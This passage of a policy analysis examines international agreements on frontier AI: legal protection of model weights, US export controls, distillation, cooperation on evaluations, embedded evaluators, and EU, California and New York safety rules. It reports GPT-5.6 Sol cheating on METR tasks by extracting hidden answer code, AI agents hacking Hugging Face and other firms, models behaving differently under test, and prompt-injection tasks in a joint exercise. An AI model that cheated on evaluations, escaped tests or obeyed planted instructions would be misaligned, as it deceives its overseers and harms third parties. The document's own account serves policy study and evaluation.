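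*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* also considers a database right in model weights arguable, but it cites earlier work instead of arguing this in detail. *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), by the French law firm Dreyfus, calls the right ill-suited because a model holds learned relationships and patterns and does not simply gather data. Based on the existing rulings, a court would probably refuse protection.

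Even a favorable ruling would help only some developers, since Article 11 reserves the right for makers based in the EU. Mistral AI in Paris could sue a Lyon company that copied its weights, but a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou with no EU establishment could not. It would need a European subsidiary that itself commissioned and paid for the training, which costs far more than setting up an office to collect price data.

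### Licences for open weights

The missing property right matters most to developers who publish weights with conditions attached. Meta's licences for its Llama models, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Without a property right, such a licence is only a contract, which binds only the people who accept it. Someone who gets the file from a third party may owe Meta nothing. Wolters Kluwer's *The Jungle Bird, El Diablo, and the Zombie* likewise says that most open licences have no effect on material that copyright does not cover.

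The database right could partly fill this gap for European developers. Since *CV-Online*, an owner can stop only those uses that threaten its chance of recovering its investment. A developer that gives its weights away would struggle to show such a threat, unless it also sold a hosted version and the copier was taking its customers.

*The Jungle Bird* concludes that nothing justifies a new right for trained models, because developers can already control access through their servers, technical locks and their hold on the training data. That reasoning works for closed models, but developers of open models have given up that control, usually on purpose. Few companies therefore have much reason to lobby for a property right in weights. The pressure for an agreement comes from governments worried about security.

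Those governments might want to keep closed weights from being stolen or exported, which mainly means guarding a few companies' servers. Or they might want to set conditions for publishing open weights, such as tests before release or a ban on releasing models above some level of danger. The United States has tried to do the first.

### American controls on closed weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights. The weight controls covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and officials would normally refuse a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues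 New Framework for AI Diffusion* lists an exception for weights that anyone could download.

The threshold could also rise. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule exempted any closed model trained with less computing than the most advanced published one. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with ten times the threshold, every American closed model below that level would have become free to export. The drafters evidently saw no point in restricting a model when the public could download a comparable one.

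On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that Commerce had only told its staff to ignore the rule, which was still legally in effect a year later. Many accounts, including Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), treat the announcement as the end of the rule.

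The Commerce Department finally removed most of its earlier rule, including the control on weights, in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centers selling large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) presented this as closing a way around the limits on chip shipments. The United States now tries to restrict what developers need to produce weights, but has no general control on the weights themselves. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

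### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Between those two decisions, Commerce used its export powers to restrict access to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On June 12, 2026, it told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could access them. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Rozenshtein, the government's side said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards in a way that could help build a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

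The order had an uncertain legal basis, because people who use a model over the internet never receive its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS had earlier said that being able to access a technology does not by itself release it, and had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Handing over the weights probably would count as a release, so a control limited to weights would have had a stronger legal basis. Rozenshtein notes, however, that it would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees.

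Commerce first eased the order for named organizations and for Anthropic's foreign staff, in a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Foreign customers nevertheless learned that Washington could cut them off from an American model within hours, which gives them a reason to prefer weights they can download and keep.

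*The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Weights kept on a company's servers nearly have one, so the objection is stronger against controls on published models.

### Copying a model by questioning it

A competitor can copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this.

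American trade secret law allows people to take apart a product they bought to learn how it works. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains that a competitor that pays for access to a model and studies its answers appears to be doing the same. The counterargument is that the competitor obtains the model's learned abilities, which cost the developer billions of dollars, rather than merely studying a finished product. A developer can forbid distillation in its terms of use, but a contract claim is of limited use against a company abroad that signed up under false names.

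The Database Directive's ban on systematically taking small parts of a database would not help, because a model's answer is not part of its weights file. American export law may not help either. The Commerce Department might argue that the risk of distillation makes giving access to a model equivalent to handing it over. But compiled software can also be reverse engineered, and the rules do not treat giving it to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

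The Remote Access Security Act, which the US House of Representatives passed in January 2026, might affect distillation indirectly because it would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. It was not yet law when Commerce acted against Anthropic in June. An agreement that protected only weights files would not cover distillation.

### Who wants open weights

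China has the clearest interest in openness. Premier Li Qiang told the World Internet Conference in November 2026 that China would pursue "open innovation" and technology transfer, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026). Open models bring Chinese companies users and influence in places where their paid services might not, so the government would give up an advantage by agreeing to restrict them.

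In the United States, companies that sell access to closed models would gain from limits on free models, while companies that build products on those models would have to pay more. A government worried about depending on China could restrict the use of Chinese open models, but American companies could still publish their own.

The EU both promotes open weights and regulates them. According to Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026), publicly funded AI projects in the EU must publish their models, or at least the weights. The EU's AI Act spares open-source developers some paperwork, but not if their model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Act therefore already attaches conditions to releasing the most powerful open models.

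Open models play the same role for countries without large AI developers that cheap foreign data played in the database dispute. In Uganda, former Google scientist Ernest Mwebaze used Alibaba's open model Qwen to build a system that gives farmers weather and farming advice in local languages. Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has an interest in promoting such stories, reports that he chose Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to adapt. A ban on powerful open models would raise costs for users like these, and their governments would want something in return for agreeing to it.

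In the Paris Declaration, as published by the Dutch government, developers acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards but also want to preserve the benefits of open weights. They do not promise to withhold any model.

### A file that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people copy them to their own machines, where they can run the model and remove its safeguards without contacting the developer. A court can order a website to take the file down, but it cannot find every private copy.

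Published model weights cannot be recalled. This undermines reciprocity, which depends on being able to withdraw a benefit, as the United States could under its chip law. Suppose two countries agree not to publish models that could help design a biological weapon, and one of them breaks the agreement. The other could publish its own model in retaliation, but that would only add to the danger. It would have to punish the breach some other way, for instance through trade or access to chips.

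One breach is also enough to defeat the purpose. If each of five countries has a 90 percent chance of keeping its promise, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five do is 59 percent. With ten countries it falls to 35 percent. The database right, by contrast, could work in Europe although most of the world ignored it, because European courts could still stop sales in Europe.

A promise to delay publishing model weights is more realistic than a promise never to publish them. A few months could be enough for companies to fix software flaws that the model would help attackers find. The agreement would also be easier to repair after a breach, because a country that broke it once could lose early access to the next model. Governments can also put pressure on the companies that host large open models, since running these models for many users takes many chips. Smaller versions,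 however, may run on an ordinary computer.

### The five questions

| Question | Protecting closed weights | Conditions for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Does the leading producer country gain? | Yes, the United States | Divided in the United States; China would lose |
| Can its domestic law and politics deliver? | Mostly, with existing powers | Doubtful in the United States |
| Is exclusion costly and hard to avoid? | For countries that need American chips | No, outsiders can still download |
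| Is there evidence the rule works? | Almost none | Almost none |
| Is it tied to something else states want? | Possibly, to chips | Not so far |

An agreement to protect closed weights has a fair chance among American allies. They could carry it out largely under existing trade secret and export laws, and unlike ACTA, it would take nothing away from the public. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that nine governments have agreed to identify and safeguard AI technologies exposed to risks involving China. It is unclear whether that agreement covers weights.

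A similar agreement with China would be harder to trust. In September 2015 the United States and China promised not to conduct or support online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain, and three years later American officials accused China of breaking the promise. China might become more interested in an agreement if its companies began keeping their best models closed, much as Japan passed a chip law in 1985 that its own manufacturers could use.

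An agreement on open weights does worse on nearly every question. United States export rules exempt published software, and opponents would argue that a ban on publishing weights violates free speech. The country with the most to lose from the rule could stay out and keep publishing models that everyone could use. Countries would accept conditions more readily if they got something else in return, such as early access to closed models.

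These answers suggest three predictions, which are inferences with rough odds:

1. Commerce will not have restored a general export control on closed weights by December 31, 2027 (about 75 percent). It has just removed one that it never enforced, and the June letter showed that it can act against a single company. A serious theft of weights would be the likeliest reason for a reversal.
2. The G20 summit that ends on November 28, 2027 will not adopt a text that prohibits the release of any class of open-weight model (about 95 percent). China and the United States can each block one.
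3. The United States will not have banned private companies in general from using Chinese open-weight models by December 31, 2027 (about 90 percent). A government-wide ban for federal contractors is more likely, because agencies can write it into their contracts.

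## Agreements on evaluating AI models

Governments have cooperated more on evaluations than on model weights. Staff of public testing institutes compare methods and run tests together without needing legislative approval. Mutual recognition would be harder. Under it, a country would accept another's test of a model instead of running its own. Developers could then avoid repeating the same tests in several countries, and a government with few skilled testers could rely on a country that has more.

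### Two institutes, one model

Suppose the British institute reports that a new model solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and Canada has to decide whether to rely on that result.

Canada needs to know which version of a model Britain tested. Developers change their models often, and cloud companies can run the same model with different settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, therefore advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to record both the version and the company that ran it.

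Test results also depend on which version of a model the testers can access. The public version refuses many hacking requests, so testing it measures its safeguards as well as its hacking ability. The test method includes the choice of tasks, the number of attempts and how they are graded. Canada may also want to act at a different threshold from Britain's. It also has to know who paid the testers and whether the developer could change their report.

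Suppose the model solves 20 of the 100 tasks every time, another 40 half the time, and the remaining 40 never. The British institute gives it one attempt at each task, so it solves about 20 + 20 = 40. The Canadian institute gives it ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works. The chance of ten failures in a row on a task the model solves half the time is about one in a thousand, so the Canadian score is about 60. If both governments restrict models that solve at least 50 tasks, Canada will restrict this one and Britain will not, although neither institute made a mistake.

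The Canadian figure is the better guide to what a patient attacker could do. If Canada shares its record of every attempt, Britain can calculate both scores, but Canada can't calculate both from a British record of single attempts. Sharing records doesn't make up for a difference in access to the model. If the British had tested the public version and it had refused a quarter of the tasks, they would have reported a score of about 30, and their data would not have shown what the model could do without its safeguards.

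A single tester can get very different results from the same runs, depending on how it counts cheating. In June 2026 METR (2026), an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400) when METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when METR counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. A treaty with a 24-hour threshold would have needed a rule on how to count cheating before anyone could apply it to this model.

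### Ten governments and three exercises

The group behind the guidance began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China and India are not members. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, quote a draft document that called the change a "re-focus". Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names that year. A network about measurement is probably easier for the United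 States to stay in than one about safety. NIST, a US government agency, published the members' agreed practices on its website in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a small pilot in November 2024 on one of Meta's Llama models. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a second exercise, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and the United States is not on the list of participants.

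The third exercise was the largest, and the United States again stayed out. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the other nine members tested AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves.

Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes translated 156 tasks from English into eight other languages and gave them to two models. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data elsewhere. An agent passed if it refused the harmful request or ignored the hidden instruction. The larger model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent.

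People and two other AI models graded the answers. Depending on the language, the first model's grades differed from the human grades in 15 to 36 percent of cases, and the second's in 23 to 41 percent. Both models usually graded more leniently than people did. Institutes that rely on automated grading could therefore report different safety levels for the same behavior.

The pass rates are rough. Each model was tested once per language, and a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks. The Canadian and French chapters give different English pass rates for the larger model, 57.1 and 60 percent. The smaller model scored higher on protecting sensitive information in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team suspected that this was because it was worse at using the tools in Farsi. If so, its Farsi score would fall as it became more capable.

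Britain led the other half, which covered hacking. British, Australian and EU testers ran the same two open-weight models on two public sets of exercises, one with 79 tasks and a much harder one with 40, and gave each model ten attempts per task. The three institutes started from a common setup, then each varied different settings. This design shows which settings affect the score, but not whether the institutes would reach the same score if they worked separately.

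Most settings mattered less than the testers expected. Doubling the amount of text a model could read and write before it had to stop added almost no successes. More randomness in the answers lowered one model's score and did not change the other's, although the closing recommendations reverse which model was affected. For about half of the tasks in the easier set, the models succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so the imaginary model above is plausible.

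Faults in the test environment were more troublesome. Signs of them appeared in 40 percent of one model's failed attempts and 13 percent of the other's. One task referred to the file "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Three institutes that shared this task would have agreed on a score that was too low, so agreement between institutes does not prove that a result is right.

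### What the members have agreed

*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists what the members had settled by February 2026. They agreed that evaluators should decide the purpose of a test in advance, publish their methods so that others can repeat it, and state the uncertainty in their results. They had not agreed on how flexible report templates should be. They also had not decided how much to publish, because the details of a test for dangerous abilities could help someone reproduce those abilities.

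They finished their first detailed guidance in Seoul in July. Under the guidance, evaluators should use the same scoring rules for every model but may use different prompts when the aim is to measure the most each model can do. They should adjust their prompts on one part of the questions, typically 70 to 80 percent, and report results only from the rest, because they might otherwise tune a prompt to suit the particular questions they report on.

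The guidance covers tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the interpretation of results, which are the parts a treaty on frontier models would need most. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will focus particularly on agents next. South Korea and Singapore have already jointly tested whether agents leak data while doing customer service and office work, as Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes.

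### Assessors inside the companies

Anyone can test an open-weight model, so the three institutes could run identical hacking exercises. Institutes outside the EU have mostly relied on the developer's consent to test unreleased closed models.

Testing a model just before release can also come too late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the British evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model could do harm while a company is still using it internally. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't examine by testing the finished model. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

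Anthropic was the first to agree. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and desks. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove sensitive information.

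That power mattered within three weeks. On November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

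An earlier METR pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had less of this problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Two reports on different subjects are weak evidence, but deeper access probably gives evaluators more secrets that they cannot publish. This complicates mutual recognition, because a foreign government then gets a better-informed conclusion that it is less able to check.

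OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four groups: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups choose what to publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but pointed out that the pilots offered less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

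Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed, among other terms, to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so foreign governments that read Apollo's findings can tell what the team was not allowed to examine.

### Testers who need permission

One objection to these agreements is that a company can end the access it has granted. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that hosts some of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot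 remove its supervisors.

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on nonpublic information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR has nonetheless criticized a company that gave it access. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research, and the original review found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic later gave METR more access, which counts against the simplest version of the objection. A subtler version survives, because outsiders cannot see which criticisms a tester softened, or which problems it never investigated, for fear of losing access.

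In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than a hundred researchers and organization leaders proposed that evaluators should not do other significant business with the company they evaluate or accept payment that depends on their findings. They also proposed that companies admit several groups of evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. These conditions would make bias less likely, but a company could still end an arrangement. Preventing that would take a law or at least a fixed-term contract.

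Government institutes have a different conflict of interest. A government that wants a developer to invest in its country, or is proud that the developer is based there, may be reluctant to publish a damaging result about it. France, for example, would have to persuade other governments that it tests Mistral as strictly as it tests OpenAI.

### Measuring before legislating

The EU first evaluated the database right nine years after creating it. Ten governments are already comparing AI tests, though most of them have no binding rule about frontier models. Testers can catch a wrong file name in an exercise before any company is fined because of it. Negotiators will also find it easier to argue about a threshold if their scores mean the same thing.

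But measuring first may do little to bring about an agreement. WIPO's studies did not lead to a database treaty, and TRIPS spread on weak evidence. The joint exercises have also covered how to test but not yet whether testing prevents harm, which a skeptical government would want to know before accepting any duties.

Chemical safety is an encouraging precedent for doing things in this order. The members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wrote common guidelines for testing chemicals. Since 1981 they have had to accept data from one another's laboratories if the work follows those guidelines and an agreed standard of laboratory practice. Each government still decides whether a chemical is too dangerous to sell. Under a similar agreement, Britain in the example above would accept the Canadian record of a thousand attempts and then apply its own scoring rule and threshold.

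AI models are harder to treat this way. Unlike chemicals, they can change from one year to the next, and some behave differently when they recognize a test. National inspectors check chemical laboratories, but nobody yet inspects AI evaluators. Recognition can be slow even where inspectors are established. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories but only began doing so in 2017.

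### The five questions

| Question | Shared testing methods | Mutual recognition of results |
|---|---|---|
| Does the leading producer country gain? | Somewhat, from fewer conflicting tests | Its developers would; its government would give up some control |
| Can its domestic law and politics deliver? | Yes, without new laws | Doubtful |
| Is exclusion costly and hard to avoid? | No, the guidance is public | Possibly, if outsiders had to repeat tests |
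| Is there evidence the rule works? | Some, for finding errors in tests | None for AI |
| Is it tied to something else states want? | No | Possibly, to market access |

Shared evaluation methods resemble the agreements that spread because they required little. Mutual recognition of tests has a problem even before the five questions arise, because a developer saves nothing by having its test accepted abroad unless its customers' governments require one. Mutual recognition will therefore have to wait for binding rules, which may differ enough to make it difficult.

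The following forecasts for December 31, 2027 are inferences, and the odds are rough. By that date, the International Network will probably have published guidance on testing AI agents (about 85 percent), since its members have named this as their next subject and published their first guidance about seven months after the San Diego meeting. The United States is less likely to have joined at least two other members in a new joint exercise with published results (about 35 percent), because it missed the last two. Leaving aside arrangements within the EU, no two governments will have a binding agreement in force to accept each other's evaluations of frontier models in place of their own (about 95 percent).

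## Agreements on frontier AI safety standards

The European Union and California have binding safety rules for frontier developers, and New York's take effect on January 1, 2027. The US federal government relies on a promise that six companies made at the White House in September 2026. No treaty connects these rules, so negotiators of an international agreement on safety standards would have to start from texts with different scope, requirements and penalties.

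### The rules in December 2026

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. A developer whose model poses a systemic risk must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to withdraw a model from the EU market.

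The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories of its safety chapter promise to write a risk framework, send the AI Office a report on each new model, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. When the Code opened for signature, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign still has the Act's duties but must find its own way to show that it meets them.

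Signing the Code does not guarantee compliance either. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, explain that only a harmonized standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act also removed the Commission's power to extend the Code to companies that had not signed it.

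The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law lets each company choose its own thresholds instead of setting a required level of safety, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its framework.

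Developers must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The definition is narrow, so a model that escaped a test and hacked another company would probably not count if nobody was hurt and the damage was modest, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act originally differed from California's law, but amendments in March 2026 brought the two close together. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, both laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. But New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and requires larger developers to disclose their main owners. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley,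 lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a federal text that is not a law. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that each company promises to monitor its models, give an internal team the power to check that monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have independent directors oversee the results. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it.

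On December 3 the White House announced the first deadlines. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by January 31. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

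Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may audit or what independence requires, so a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai runs an audit firm that would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation.

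| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers offering models in the EU; extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, prevent theft | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; possible withdrawal of the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Risk framework, model reports, incident deadlines | No separate penalty; the Act still applies |
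| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow own framework, report incidents in 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Same thresholds as California | Much the same, but report incidents in 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Joint Commitment | Six companies | Internal controls, outside audit, board oversight | No legal penalty |

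For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the largest possible EU fine would be $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The EU has yet to use these powers against a frontier developer. Its first case may concern AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and three other firms. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies and could open investigations that month. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the drafters were thinking of deliberate trials when they set that limit,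 not escapes. If the companies win this argument, the EU's rules will have little effect on accidents during development.

### Market access instead of reciprocity

The database right was a benefit that the EU could withhold from the Ohio publisher in the earlier examples, whereas the AI Act imposes duties. A developer in San Francisco takes on these duties as soon as it offers its model in the EU, whatever American law requires. A Dublin subsidiary could have given the Ohio publisher the database right, but having one would not change the developer's duties.

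The EU therefore needs no treaty to regulate American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe. But the same design gives foreign governments little reason to copy the Act. If Congress passed an identical law, American developers would still have to comply with the European one. A developer that already pays to comply in Europe might want a similar law at home to bind its rivals, but most of its large rivals also sell in Europe.

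The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does give foreign governments a reason to bring their rules closer to the EU's. Like the AI Act, it applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU. It also restricts sending personal data abroad, except to countries whose protection the Commission has judged adequate. The European Court of Justice interprets "adequate" as essentially equivalent to the EU's own protection. A call centre in Tokyo can handle French customers' records without a special contract because the Commission approved Japan in 2019. Japan had adopted extra rules for European data to get that approval. The Commission approved Argentina in 2003, under an earlier EU law, and South Korea in 2021.

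An adequacy decision resembles the reciprocity condition for databases, since both depend on the foreign country's law. Adequacy decisions worked better partly because far more companies move personal data across borders than sell databases. The Commission also approved a series of countries, while the only known agreement on databases covers the Isle of Man. Companies in other countries can use standard Commission-approved contracts, but these add work to every transfer.

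Even so, the adequacy rule has not led the United States to pass a general federal privacy law. The Commission instead accepted special arrangements for American companies that promised to follow certain rules. The European Court struck down the first arrangement in 2015 and its replacement in 2020, and a third has operated since 2023. Both sides considered the trade in data too valuable to stop, so they negotiated these arrangements despite the difference in their laws.

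The AI Act offers no equivalent of an adequacy decision to countries that regulate frontier models well. The GDPR's record is therefore weak evidence that other governments will copy the Act, but better evidence that foreign companies will comply with it.

### Which countries have copied the Act

The AI Act could spread because companies follow it worldwide or because governments pass similar laws. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether companies will follow it. One side argues that AI differs from data protection. Under the GDPR, many companies rebuilt their data systems for Europe and had no reason to keep a weaker version elsewhere, whereas an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full European documentation only in Europe. The other side argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that customizing a model for each market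 would cost too much.

Safety testing is more likely than disclosure to spread beyond the EU. Suppose a developer spends $20 million testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon and making it refuse such requests, and another $1 million writing the report for Brussels. Customers in Brazil also benefit from the tests and the changes to the model, but the developer can keep the report from them. It is hard to tell how much of any such spread the EU caused, because the California Legislature found in 2025 that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice.

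Governments have mostly not copied the binding parts. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, as they stood on July 30, 2026. Sixteen covered at least three of four subjects: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But just 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Only the EU and South Korea had economy-wide laws in force that required AI providers to assess serious risks, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required model developers to evaluate their models.

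South Korea's rules are the closest to the European approach, since they also cover models above a capability threshold and let officials designate others. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria have drafted mandatory duties for providers but have not enacted them.

The sample of countries is not random, and Schwab and colleagues based their categories partly on the AI Act, so other approaches may appear less substantial than they are. The Act is also only two years old. Europe adopted its first common data protection law in 1995, and many of the laws modeled on it came a decade or more later.

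The clearest case of copying so far is between two American states. Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for others, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and six months later New York adopted much of its wording. SB 53 had no reciprocity condition, and California had no way to punish New York for refusing to follow it. The few companies covered by both laws were already preparing the documents California required, so New York could require them too at almost no extra cost. The copyright treaties of 1996 also spread partly because they required little change.

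### Accepting another government's rules

California's SB 53 also allows developers to follow federal incident reporting rules in place of its own. The state's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as SB 53, and a developer can then declare that it will follow that instead.

If Congress required developers to report incidents to a federal agency within 72 hours, California could designate that rule as an alternative to its own. A developer that chose the federal rule would not have to file a second report with the state. If it took ten days to report, it would break both federal and California law, even though ten days is within California's own limit. A federal rule that allowed 30 days would not qualify for designation.

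New York's law has a similar clause, according to the American law firm Davis Polk. Neither state's clause covers foreign rules or the published frameworks. The clauses also have little to apply to for now, because Congress has not agreed on a frontier AI law. The Joint Commitment would not qualify either, since it does not require incident reports.

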